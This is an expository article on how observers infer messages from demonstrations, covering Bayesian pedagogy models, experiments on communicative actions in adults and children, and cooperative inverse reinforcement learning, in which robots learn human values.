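Amplification can be much stronger when teaching takes effort. In the version of the park where the route over the grass is slightly longer, seeing the walker use the pavement lowers a literal observer's belief that the grass is allowed only to 0.42, because the walker may be taking the shorter route. A pragmatic observer who expects the walker to take the longer route over the grass 87% of the time, if the grass is allowed, ends up at 0.12.

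The other effect is *deviation attribution*. When a step serves no practical purpose, a pragmatic observer can explain it as a signal, while a literal observer has to attribute it to error.

In the coloured-tile experiment, people who were showing a partner which tiles were safe went out of their way to step on the safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone who is only doing the task steps unnecessarily onto an orange tile 5% of the time if orange is safe and 1% of the time if it is dangerous. For someone who is showing, the figures are 60% and 1%. If two observers are each 50% sure that orange is safe, seeing one such step makes a literal observer, who assumes the person is only doing the task, 83% sure, and a pragmatic observer, who assumes the person is showing, 98% sure.

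After four such steps, both observers are practically certain that orange is safe, but they have reached very different conclusions about the person. On the literal reading, four unnecessary steps in a row had a probability of 1 in 160,000 even if orange is safe. A literal observer who is also judging how careful the person is will decide that they are wandering, and will treat a later detour around a purple tile as weak evidence that purple is dangerous. On the pragmatic reading, the four steps had a probability of 13% and the person still looks competent, so the same detour is good evidence.

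Both effects require an action that is already some evidence to a literal observer. The demonstrator in this theory plans for such an observer, so they have no reason to choose an action from which that observer would learn nothing. If the walker raises their hat at the edge of the lawn, the theory can't explain how this could be a message about the grass, although two friends could easily agree on such a signal. Repeated steps on orange tiles work without any agreement because they are already slight evidence that orange is safe.

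### How far the reasoning goes

The walker can also plan for a friend who reads actions pragmatically. That friend would be certain the grass is permitted after seeing a step on it, and would put the probability at 1/5 after seeing a walk on the pavement. So when the grass is permitted, the walker now takes it five times as often as the pavement. An observer who expects this and sees the walker take the pavement puts the probability that the grass is permitted at 1/7.

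| Who the walker plans for | How often the walker takes the grass, if allowed | Observer's belief that grass is allowed, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/3 (literal observer) |
| The literal observer | 3/4 | 1/5 (pragmatic observer) |
| The pragmatic observer | 5/6 | 1/7 |
| The observer one level above | 7/8 | 1/9 |

The belief keeps falling towards zero, but each level lowers it by less than the one before, and it takes 50 levels to get below 1%. A more decisive demonstrator makes most of these levels unnecessary. If the walker favours the more informative route by 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the pragmatic observer's belief drops straight to 1/11. If the walker always takes the more informative route, one pavement crossing proves that there is a ban.

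Ho and colleagues call this series of levels a *cognitive hierarchy*, a term from a 2004 model of strategic games by the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong (a different Ho). The lowest-level player doesn't think about the others. Every other player assumes that the rest reason through fewer levels than they do. A few levels are usually enough, and Ho and colleagues mostly stop at the pragmatic observer.

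There is some evidence from language that people adjust how much pragmatic reasoning they do to suit the speaker. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) compared interpretations of what children and adults say, and found that a listener's view of how well the speaker reasons affects the interpretation. This adjustment is sensible because a listener who expects too much subtlety from a small child will infer messages the child didn't intend. People also vary in how readily they reason pragmatically, and Mayn's dissertation identifies cognitive factors that predict some of this variation.

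*Cooperative inference*, an approach developed by Shafto and others, has no top level. It looks for a pair of strategies in which the demonstrator and the observer are both right about each other:

P_obs(R | D) ∝ P_dem(D | R) × P(R)

P_dem(D | R) ∝ P_obs(R | D) × P(D)

R is what the demonstrator wants to convey, P(R) is the observer's prior belief, and P(D) is the demonstrator's prior preference for one demonstration over another. The usual way to solve the two equations is to alternate between them, which is how we built the table above. If both priors are uniform, this only requires rescaling the rows of a table so that each adds up to one, then doing the same to the columns, and repeating. This procedure is called Sinkhorn iteration.

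Yang and colleagues start the calculation with the learner instead of the teacher in their version of the two-by-two case. They get the same fractions, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, but these are now the probabilities that the teacher picks the ambiguous datum when teaching the hypothesis that has a clearer one.

Yang and colleagues proved that going back and forth converges in many cases with equal numbers of hypotheses and demonstrations. Wang and colleagues extended the proof to tables of any shape, as long as every hypothesis fits at least one demonstration and every demonstration fits at least one hypothesis.

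Settling down does not guarantee that the two understand each other perfectly. For tables with as many demonstrations as hypotheses, Yang and colleagues proved that communication becomes perfect only if there is exactly one way to pair every hypothesis with a different demonstration that fits it. The park meets this condition because the ban must be paired with the pavement, which leaves the grass for permission.

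It no longer does once walkers can make mistakes. Suppose the literal observer expects walkers to end up on the wrong surface one time in ten. Both routes are then compatible with both rules, so there are two ways to match each route to a different rule. After a pavement crossing, the belief that the grass is allowed falls from 0.36 for the literal observer to 0.27 for the pragmatic one and 0.26 for the next observer in the recursion, and it can never fall below 0.25. A step on the grass becomes weaker evidence that the grass is allowed, with the belief falling from 0.83 toward 0.75, because the recursion evens out the strength of the two messages.

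Convergence is also faster in the version of the park with slips, where each level cuts the remaining distance to the final answer by about three quarters, so two or three levels are enough. Without slips, convergence is slow because one entry in the table, the permitted walker on the pavement, has to shrink to zero. Wang and colleagues note that such entries generally slow convergence.

According to *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), rational speech act models of language nevertheless stop after one or two steps, and several models of teaching and of robots learning human values stop after one. Wang and colleagues argue that stopping this early is in many cases far from the best available strategy, and much more sensitive to mistakes about what the partner is thinking.

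They also prove that the fully worked-out strategy is robust, meaning that sufficiently small differences between the two partners' assumptions change the result only slightly. How small the differences must be depends on the case. If the literal observer in the park thinks that one walker in a hundred strays onto forbidden grass, instead of none, the final belief after a pavement crossing is 9% instead of zero. The proof also assumes that both partners are cooperating, so it does not cover an observer who wrongly believes they are being taught.

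### What observers gain

The park suggests how much a pragmatic reading should help. Yang and colleagues measure how well communication succeeds by the average probability that the observer assigns to the truth. This is 0.67 if the walker ignores the friend and the friend reads the walker's actions literally. It rises to 0.75 if the walker teaches, and to 0.80 if the friend also reads pragmatically. In this example, the demonstrator's teaching adds more than the observer's pragmatic reading.

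Ho and colleagues made the same comparison with people. Experiment 1b used the 464 recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, half from people who were showing and half from people only doing the task. Each new participant watched one recording, judged whether each of the three colours was safe or dangerous, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants started with a 15-cent bonus and gained or lost five cents per answer.

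Half the participants also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. The experimenters gave this instruction whether or not it was true, to separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of the interpretation. Two participants saw each combination of recording and instruction, for a total of about 1,850 participants.

Watching someone who was showing multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Being told that the demonstration was communicative multiplied them by 1.14, an effect that was barely statistically significant. An observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Being told this did not detectably help more when it was true, though a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

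Telling observers that they were being taught raised their confidence by 3.6 points, about as much as watching someone who was showing did (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy much less. Inferential amplification predicts some extra confidence, but observers who were told they were being taught gained more than their answers justified, at least compared with those who saw better demonstrations.

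The 2018 paper reports an observer experiment with the same design, the same number of recordings and almost identical statistics. It appears to be an earlier report of the same data, so it doesn't count as a replication, but it adds a comparison with simulated observers. The pragmatic observer, which the paper calls "sophisticated", gave the correct answers a higher probability than the literal observer did, and people's judgments followed the same broad pattern. Ho and colleagues chose the simulated demonstrators' settings to make their paths resemble human ones, so the match is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

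The 2018 paper also refitted the demonstrators' behaviour separately for each of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. A model that plans for an observer's beliefs fitted significantly better in seven of the eight for people who were showing, but in only one for people who were just doing the task, and that one could easily be chance.

Experiment 2b used the recordings with the jumper tiles, and observers had to decide whether the tiles worked 75% or 25% of the time. Each of the 320 participants watched all 16 rounds by one demonstrator, as often as they liked, and again only half were told that their partner was trying to show them something. The paper reports that watching someone who was showing multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3, though the coefficient printed beside that figure implies about 2.5. The instruction about the partner's intent had no detectable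 effect on accuracy, and neither the instruction nor the kind of demonstration affected confidence.

The estimated effect of the instruction in Experiment 2b is compatible with anything from a 19% reduction in the odds to a 20% increase. This includes the 14% increase found in Experiment 1b, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. Together, the experiments suggest that most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did, and that telling people to expect a message helped little or not at all.

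Ho and colleagues suggest that pragmatic interpretation could add little in the second experiment. Observers had to choose between two possibilities instead of eight, and the demonstrations alone may have made them certain of the answer. The simulated observers hardly differed in Experiment 2b either, which gives this explanation some independent support. People who watched someone merely doing the task did have room to improve, but those recordings contained no deliberate message to interpret.

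The experiments may also underestimate how much people gain from reading actions pragmatically. The comparison group received no instruction about the demonstrator's intentions, so its members could still infer that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Someone who watches a partner hop back and forth over the same two tiles may well realize that it is a message, particularly after 16 rounds together. If so, many of the supposedly literal observers were reading pragmatically too, and the experiments measured only what the instruction added.

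Observers in these experiments also answered only after the demonstration had finished. By then, a literal observer has often reached the same conclusion as a pragmatic one, as the two pavement crossings in the park suggest. Ho and colleagues note that their models also predict how beliefs change during a demonstration, a prediction they did not test, and that larger differences might appear in longer and more complex tasks.

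## How an observer tells whether an action is meant to communicate

In some experiments, Ho and colleagues told observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them something. In ordinary life, nobody tells us this, so the friend in the park has to work out both whether the walker is sending a message and what the message is.

### Inferring the intention along with the message

An *uncertain pragmatic observer* infers the state of the world and the kind of demonstrator together. In Ho and colleagues' version, the observer considers every possible combination of the two and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each.

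In the earlier coloured-tile example, someone only doing the task has a 5% chance of stepping unnecessarily onto an orange tile if orange is safe, while someone showing the task has a 60% chance. If orange is dangerous, the chance is 1% for both. The observer starts out 50% sure that orange is safe and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the person is showing the task.

| Unnecessary steps onto orange | Belief that orange is safe | Belief that the person is showing |
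|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 91% | 53% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 94% |

The two conclusions support each other. If the person is showing, the step makes more sense and is stronger evidence that orange is safe. After one step, the belief that orange is safe lies between the literal observer's 83% and the pragmatic observer's 98%.

A demonstrator who understands this has a reason to signal that a message is coming. Suppose that people who are showing make eye contact before acting 80% of the time, and other people do so 10% of the time. Eye contact then raises the observer's belief that the person is showing from 10% to 47%, and a single step onto orange afterwards leaves the observer 97% sure that orange is safe. Ho and colleagues suggest that their framework could explain such signals as the first part of a larger plan to inform.

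They tested the uncertain observer on the paths people took in their experiments. It assigned a higher probability of intending to inform to people who were showing the task than to people who were only doing it, by about 9 percentage points with the coloured tiles and 17 with the jumper tiles. All three observers, literal, uncertain and pragmatic, learned more from showing than from doing. With the jumper tiles, showing left the literal observer about 8 points closer to the truth than doing did, the uncertain observer 9 points and the pragmatic observer 11. The differences in inferred intention are small, but they suggest that movements alone contain some evidence of an intention to inform. Because the observer was a simulation, these results don't show whether people use that evidence.

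### What makes a movement look like a message

Psychologists call signals such as eye contact or calling someone by name *ostensive cues*, because they indicate that the person is about to communicate. Adults can also recognize a new gesture as communicative without such cues. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, propose that observers look for movements that quickly reveal that they have no practical goal. An inefficient movement can still have a practical goal, since someone who zigzags across a field may be lost or avoiding mud. But almost no practical task requires the hand position of a thumbs-up. Repeating a movement that changes nothing also suggests that the movement has no practical goal.

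Royka and colleagues first showed people a point moving across a blank plane, told them it represented someone walking, and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. Across 23 paths, the further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative people thought it was (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). Another study found that repetition also raised the ratings. When the researchers added barriers that made the same paths sensible ways of getting somewhere, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. So people were taking into account the surroundings as well as the shape of the movement.

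The researchers also built a model that compares the path with every practical goal the walker might have:

P(W | a) ∝ Σ_g P(a | g) × P(g | W) × P(W)

Here a is the path, g is a possible destination, and W is the hypothesis that the walker has a practical goal. A path looks communicative if no destination explains it well. The model's final scores correlated at 0.77 with people's ratings. It underrated paths that doubled back to the start, which show early that the walker isn't going anywhere, and overrated paths that wandered towards one corner, which look practical at first. Without these two groups of paths, the correlation rose to 0.90. This supports the idea that people's judgments depend on how quickly a movement stops looking practical, although the researchers identified the two groups after seeing where the model had gone wrong.

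They then filmed a woman making ordinary movements, such as wiping her hands. In other versions, she shifted the movement to an odd position, repeated it three times, or did both. They showed the films to people in the United States and to the Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon.

| Response | United States | Tsimane' |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the displaced movement over the ordinary one as communicative | 84% | 56% |
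| Picked the repeated movement over the ordinary one | 91% | 63% |
| Thought someone else was in the room: displaced and repeated movement | 95% | 79% |
| Thought someone else was in the room: ordinary movement | 25% | 32% |
| Explained the movement as communication: displaced and repeated | 81% | 62% |
| Explained the movement as communication: ordinary | 7% | 16% |

The question about a second person is the most convincing of these tests because it never mentions communication. The figures in the last two rows exclude answers that gave neither a practical nor a communicative purpose, which were more than a third of the American answers. The first two Tsimane' results are reliably but only slightly above chance. Royka and colleagues warn that the two groups may have understood the task differently.

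These studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, as Royka and colleagues acknowledge, but a parent who slowly ties a child's shoe has both. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a visible practical goal makes an action seem less communicative. They analysed the responses of 30 students who watched one-second films of an actress making everyday movements, such as drinking from a mug. Each movement was the same whether the object was in her hand, within reach on the table, or absent. The students rated how communicative each film was from one to seven, then described what the actress was doing.

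| Where the object was | Communicativeness | Correctly named the action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.2 | 98% |
| Within reach, untouched | 5.3 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.9 | 42% |

People saw the clearest message when they could tell what the practical action would be and could also see that the actress wasn't really doing it. If only the lack of a practical explanation mattered, the films without an object should have scored highest. The result fits Ho and colleagues' view that communicative actions take their meaning from ordinary ones. It needn't contradict Royka and colleagues, who told their participants that the communicative movements were established gestures, so the movements didn't have to reveal their own meaning. Gong and colleagues let participants decide what "communicative" meant, and some may have taken it to mean "easy to understand".

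### From words to looks and points

Once an observer knows that an action is a message, the same reasoning should apply whether the message consists of words or movements. Bohn and Frank tested this in six online experiments with 231 American adults. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One held a single unfamiliar toy, and the other held an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for something, and participants chose which toy they thought it wanted. If it had wanted the toy on both tables, it could have turned to the table where that toy was alone, so it probably wanted the other one.

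In the first experiment, participants chose the new toy about 80% of the time, whether the animal looked and spoke, pointed and spoke, only pointed, or only looked. The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, where each person met only one kind of request, so people weren't just carrying over a habit from the spoken requests.

The inference also depended on what the animal knew. Participants chose the new toy 67% of the time when the animal could see both tables. They did no better than guessing when a barrier hid the other table from the animal (51%) or when the toy there appeared only after the animal had turned (45%). In three more experiments, participants chose the new toy 74% to 80% of the time after actions that the animal produced intentionally, and 53% to 64% of the time after actions that it did not.

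This is good evidence that pragmatic inference isn't confined to language. But even in the silent conditions, a caption asked participants to give the animal the toy it wanted, so they knew the look was a request and only had to work out what it meant.

### Three studies of children

In Ho and colleagues' own experiments, telling adults to expect a message made little difference. Studies of children have found larger effects, and Ho and colleagues modelled three of those studies.

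In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) had an adult bend down and switch on a light with their head while a 14-month-old watched. The adult's hands either lay free on the table or clutched a blanket. In some demonstrations, the adult first looked at the infant and called them by name. In the others, the adult ignored the infant but waited for a signal that the infant was watching. When the adult had addressed them, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult had ignored them, whether the hands were free made no detectable difference.

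On the literal model, an adult who turns on the light with their head when their hands are free either has a good reason or has made an odd choice. A good reason seems unlikely beforehand, so the infant's belief that using the head matters rises only slightly. On the pragmatic model, the adult used their head to show that it matters, so the belief rises much more. If the adult's hands are full, the head is the only option, so the infant learns little about the best method. A pragmatic infant still becomes surer that the adult wants the light on, and tries to turn it on in the usual way, by hand.

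In the second study, by Butler and Markman (2012), an experimenter was tidying up in front of three- and four-year-olds. A wooden block he had called a "blicket" ended up on some paperclips, which stuck to it. He either dropped it and said "Oops!", placed it there on purpose without engaging the child, or said "Look, watch this" and then placed it. The children then got blickets that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds who had heard "Look, watch this" explored these for longer and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them. The study found no detectable difference between the accident and the silent, deliberate act, and three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

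Ho and colleagues' literal observer thinks the experimenter is trying to put the block away. Neither the drop nor the silent placement serves that goal, so the model treats both as noise, the drop as a slip and the placement as a poor choice. In either case, the child sees paperclips stick to one block. The pragmatic observer can explain the placement as a lesson and takes the sticking as evidence chosen for the child. This account is weakest for the silent placement, since a four-year-old could easily think the experimenter wanted to see what would happen.

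In the third study, by Hernik and Csibra (2015), infants watched someone use an upturned flower pot as a tool. An unpeeled banana went under a blue pot and came out peeled. Later, the infants saw only the end of the process. If the demonstrator had addressed them at the start, they kept looking longer when the banana under the blue pot was unpeeled, which suggests that it surprised them. If she had not, the difference appeared in the first set of tests and then faded. If she had addressed them but the pot had done nothing to the banana, there was no significant difference.

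In the models, the lasting surprise comes from inferential amplification. When the pot did nothing, a literal observer would have drawn no conclusion, so there was nothing to amplify. The pragmatic model even predicts slightly more surprise at a peeled-to-peeled or unpeeled-to-unpeeled result, because a person who keeps using a tool presumably expects it to work. More than half of the infants looked longer at those results, but this could easily be chance.

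Ho and colleagues built all three models after seeing the results, and aimed to reproduce which conditions had higher results, not the exact figures. They also assumed that the children the adult addressed were pragmatic observers and the others were literal ones. The models therefore describe what a child might infer after recognizing that an action is a message, but not how the child recognizes it.

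### Natural pedagogy and its rivals

Csibra and Gergely's theory of *natural pedagogy* (2009) tries to explain that missing step. It proposes that infants are sensitive to a few specific signals, namely eye contact, the special tone adults use with babies, and turn-taking with an adult, and that these signals lead them to expect something worth learning that applies beyond the present situation, such as what blickets in general do. According to *Meaning as mentalization* (2024), infants may recognize the signals from about four or five months, perhaps innately, and can use them almost like a code, without reasoning about anyone's mind.

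The theory is therefore less demanding than the pragmatic model, though the two are compatible. Ho and colleagues suggest that natural pedagogy describes a sensible prior. Adults know many general facts that infants don't, so an adult who starts communicating with an infant is probably conveying one of those facts.

Much of the dispute concerns gaze. In 2008, Senju and Csibra reported that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after eye contact or infant-directed speech, but not after an eye-catching animation that covered the adult's face. Another group replicated this in Vanuatu, according to *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on Western parenting.

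Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, suspected that any striking human movement would be enough to make infants follow a person's gaze. They showed 22 six-month-olds films in which an actress looked at the infant, shivered while looking down, nodded, or did nothing before turning to one of two toys. The infants followed her gaze about as much after she shivered as after she looked at them, but did not follow it when she did nothing. They also looked at her head longer during the shiver and the direct gaze (about 1.5 seconds) than when she did nothing (1.2 seconds).

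Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false. Their result is evidence against the claim that infants follow gaze *only* after ostensive cues, but the sample was small and the tests for shivering and direct gaze were close to the usual threshold for significance. Shivering is also an imperfect control, because fast, repeated head movements with no practical goal are similar to what Royka and colleagues found that adults interpret as communicative. The systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021) found only a few studies that compared eye gaze directly with other ways of attracting attention, and their results were inconsistent.

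A related finding has been only partly replicated. Yoon and colleagues reported in 2008 that nine-month-olds remembered what an object was if an adult had communicated with them about it, and where it was if the adult had only reached for it. *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants* (2016) repeated the comparison with a live adult instead of a video, and varied only eye contact. With eye contact, infants again noticed a change in the object's identity but not its location. Without eye contact, they noticed both. Eye contact may therefore narrow what infants remember, which is consistent with the theory, but the study did not replicate the finding that infants remember location instead of identity when the adult does not communicate with them.

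The experiment in which an adult switched on a light with their head also has rival explanations, because the blanket changes more than the adult's options. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) argue in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* that the blanket distracts infants from the head movement. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in each condition, they got the opposite of the original pattern. Alternatively, infants may copy what is easy for their own bodies. An infant who leans over to touch a lamp with their head needs their hands on the table for support, and only the adult with free hands had theirs there.

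Neither explanation alone accounts for the effect of calling the infant's name, since the blanket and the hands were the same in both cases. A supporter of the attention account could reply that infants watch more closely after the adult greets them, even though the experimenters made sure that every infant was watching. Some evidence also suggests that infants take account of an adult's situation without any greeting. In *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions Is Context-Dependent in 1-Year-Olds* (2018), models touched a lamp with a head or a hand, with their hands either taped to the table or free, and never made eye contact. The infants' brain response to the unusual actions still depended on the context.

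Children may also copy odd actions to be like someone, not because they think the actions work. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (2023) explains that inefficient actions suit this purpose because they attract attention and a person who repeats one has probably copied it deliberately. On this view, eye contact might increase copying by making the adult seem friendly. But the study of 73 toddlers reported by Neuroscience News suggests that overimitation, or copying unnecessary actions, may not yet be a sign of social bonding at about 18 months.

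The evidence supports natural pedagogy fairly well as an account of what helps children learn, but less well as an account of what they need. The review *The development of social learning* lists several studies in which infants and toddlers copied more, or used a tool more successfully, after an adult addressed them. However, *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (2020) cites experiments in which three- and five-year-olds copied new or unnecessary actions without any such cues. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) take the middle position that children sometimes treat almost any confident, deliberate action on a new object as the way things are done, but may rely on that conclusion more if someone taught it to them.

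The evidence that toddlers use a cue is weaker when the cue is subtler. *No evidence for adult smartphone use affecting attribution of communicative intention* (Flatebø, Óturai and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 48 toddlers aged 17 to 19 months. An adult interrupted her demonstration either to use a smartphone or to fiddle with something at her wrist. Another adult would probably think that someone using a phone had stopped communicating with them. The researchers expected toddlers to think so too, and therefore to copy the two demonstrations differently, but found no evidence that they did.

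### When the demonstrator is not a helpful expert

An observer can correctly recognize an action as a message even if the message is false or unhelpful. A cyclist who takes her hands off the handlebars in front of a friend is communicating, but she wants to show how well she can ride. An observer who takes this for a lesson will wrongly conclude that people should ride without holding the handlebars. Ho and colleagues mention expensive cars and very technical questions at seminars as similar displays. These can be good evidence of wealth or cleverness because they would be hard to fake, but they are poor evidence of what anyone else should do. In the park, a walker who wants to look daring would step on the grass because it is forbidden.

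Demonstrators can also be ignorant, and their actions don't always reveal it. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs), adults jointly infer what others know and think they can learn* that ignorant people often skip information that is too hard to get, while knowledgeable people often check what they already know if checking is easy. A walker who doesn't go over to read a distant noticeboard may know the rule posted there or may just not want to walk that far.

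Models of *epistemic trust*, which Shafto, Eaves and others developed to explain how children decide whom to believe, treat the demonstrator's knowledge and helpfulness as further things to infer. Applied to demonstrations, the update becomes

b′(R, K, H | D) ∝ P(D | R, K, H) × b(R, K, H)

where R is what the observer wants to learn, K is whether the demonstrator knows it, H is whether the demonstrator wants the observer to get it right, and D is the demonstration. In the park, R is whether the grass is allowed. Suppose that a walker who doesn't know the rule picks a route at random. A deceiver acts as a teacher would if the rule were the opposite. The table shows what a friend who starts at 0.50 would conclude.

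| What the friend assumes about the walker | Belief that grass is allowed, after pavement | After grass |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly an informed teacher | 0.20 | 1 |
| Teacher, with a 20% chance of not knowing the rule | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Teacher, with a 20% chance of deceiving | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Certainly ignorant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certainly deceiving | 0.80 | 0 |

Possible ignorance weakens the evidence, and possible deception weakens it more, because a deceiver's actions support the wrong conclusion. If the chance of deception is one in five, the friend gains almost nothing from reading a pavement crossing pragmatically and ends up close to 0.33, the estimate a literal observer would reach.

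This is also why a pragmatic observer who assumes the walker is helpful is easier to mislead. A pragmatic reading leads the friend to draw stronger conclusions from the same steps. This raises the average probability that the friend gives to the truth from 0.75 to 0.80 when the walker is teaching, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20 when the walker is deceiving.

The difference is greater when a message takes effort, as with the coloured tiles. Suppose a deceiver deliberately steps on a dangerous orange tile, losing two points. A literal observer then puts the odds that orange is safe at 5 to 1, while a trusting pragmatic observer puts them at 60 to 1. The deceiver would have to take three such steps, losing six points instead of two, to have as much effect on the literal observer.

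An observer can't tell a teacher from a deceiver by the crossing alone, because both take the pavement five times in eight if the two rules are equally likely. The friend needs to find out the rule in some other way and compare it with what the walker did. If the friend is 80% sure that the walker is a teacher, sees them take the pavement and then reads a sign that allows walking on the grass, that confidence falls to 50%, because a deceiver always takes the pavement when the grass is allowed and a teacher does so only sometimes.

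## Machines that treat people as teaching them

A human observer has to work out whether a person is teaching, but the designer of a standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm assumes in advance that the person is not. Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and maximum-entropy IRL all calculate how probable a demonstration would be if the person simply wanted to do the task well, so each interprets actions as a literal observer would. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes that such algorithms still get better data from people who deliberately show a task. However, the algorithms have to treat these people's extra steps as mistakes.

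In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot learning to make coffee. Someone who makes a cup efficiently while the robot watches doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would show the robot these things, answer its questions about the buttons, and let it practice even if its first cups are undrinkable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot shouldn't adopt the reward function it infers as its own. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should make the coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

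### A game with a shared reward

Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Chance first picks a starting state and a reward function, using probabilities that both players know, and only the human sees which reward function came up. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They try to maximize

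E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Here θ is what the human wants, s_t is the state at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the two players' actions, R is the shared reward, and γ discounts later rewards.

The formula has no term for teaching or learning. A robot that knows θ will earn more of the reward it shares with the human, so the human gains by informing the robot and the robot gains by learning. In an assistance game, the human therefore has no reason to inform a robot that can't use the information to increase that reward. Ho and colleagues' demonstrator, by contrast, gets a separate bonus for correcting the observer's beliefs.

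A small example shows why the human should not act like an expert working alone. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert working alone would make two staples. From that, a robot running IRL would infer that θ is below 0.5, plan for the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that both are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

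Making one of each is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert working alone would do it only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects the human to teach can therefore infer a little more when the human makes two staples, because θ must then be below 0.45, with an average of 0.22. This extra information doesn't change what the robot makes in this game, so the whole gain comes from the change in what the human makes.

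A robot that assumes it is seeing expert demonstrations can give people a reason to demonstrate differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in whatever way helps the machine learn. In their simulations, a human steered a robot around a grid under 500 random reward functions. A robot running maximum-entropy IRL lost significantly less reward afterwards if the human had planned the demonstration by considering what the robot would infer. In their illustration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the instructive demonstrator visited both good spots.

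The robot in these simulations did best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. When it expected perfect choices, many reward functions led to the same path, so the human could not show the robot which one was right.

### Finding strategies that fit each other

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which a single agent can't see the whole state and has to keep track of probabilities instead. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. But this solution assumes that both players agree on their strategies beforehand and follow them perfectly, and a designer can't program the human to do that.

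Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the perfect human with a Boltzmann-rational one:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) × b(θ)

The first line describes how the human chooses. Q is the total reward the human and robot can expect, which depends on what the robot will do after seeing the human's action and updating its belief b. The second line describes how the robot updates b, using the first line as its model of the human. Each line depends on the other, so a solution is a pair of strategies in which each player correctly predicts how the other will act. Fisac and colleagues find a solution by working backward from the end of the game. They assume that the human sees the robot's move before choosing and can tell roughly what the robot believes.

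One example of this is a human and a robot cooking together. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, and salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out thinking that salad is more likely. On the second turn, the human does nothing. A literal robot fails to infer the right dish from this, and the meal goes wrong. From the same inaction, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it helps make soup.

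With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one the human wants, the two approaches succeed this often:

| How rational the human is | Standard IRL | Pragmatic-pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In the IRL column, the human also acts as an expert who ignores what the robot might infer, so the difference reflects changes in both the human and the robot. These results are calculated for simulated people who behave exactly as the robot's model predicts.

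Even a perfect model of human choice would leave the problem that a game can have several solutions. Suppose the human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the blue object works, but so does pressing blue for the red one, as long as the human and the robot both expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, and that a competent robot will need to do so too.

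### Why exact solutions are expensive

The single agent in the POMDP has to choose a rule that states what the human would do for every possible θ. If the human has four options and there are two recipes, there are 16 such rules. With ten recipes, there are more than a million, and the planner has to combine each rule with every action the robot might take.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing these rules. When the algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows θ, so the algorithm can directly calculate the human's best action for each θ and ignore the rest:

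α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max_{a_H} Σ_{s′} T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_{v(a_H)}(s′)

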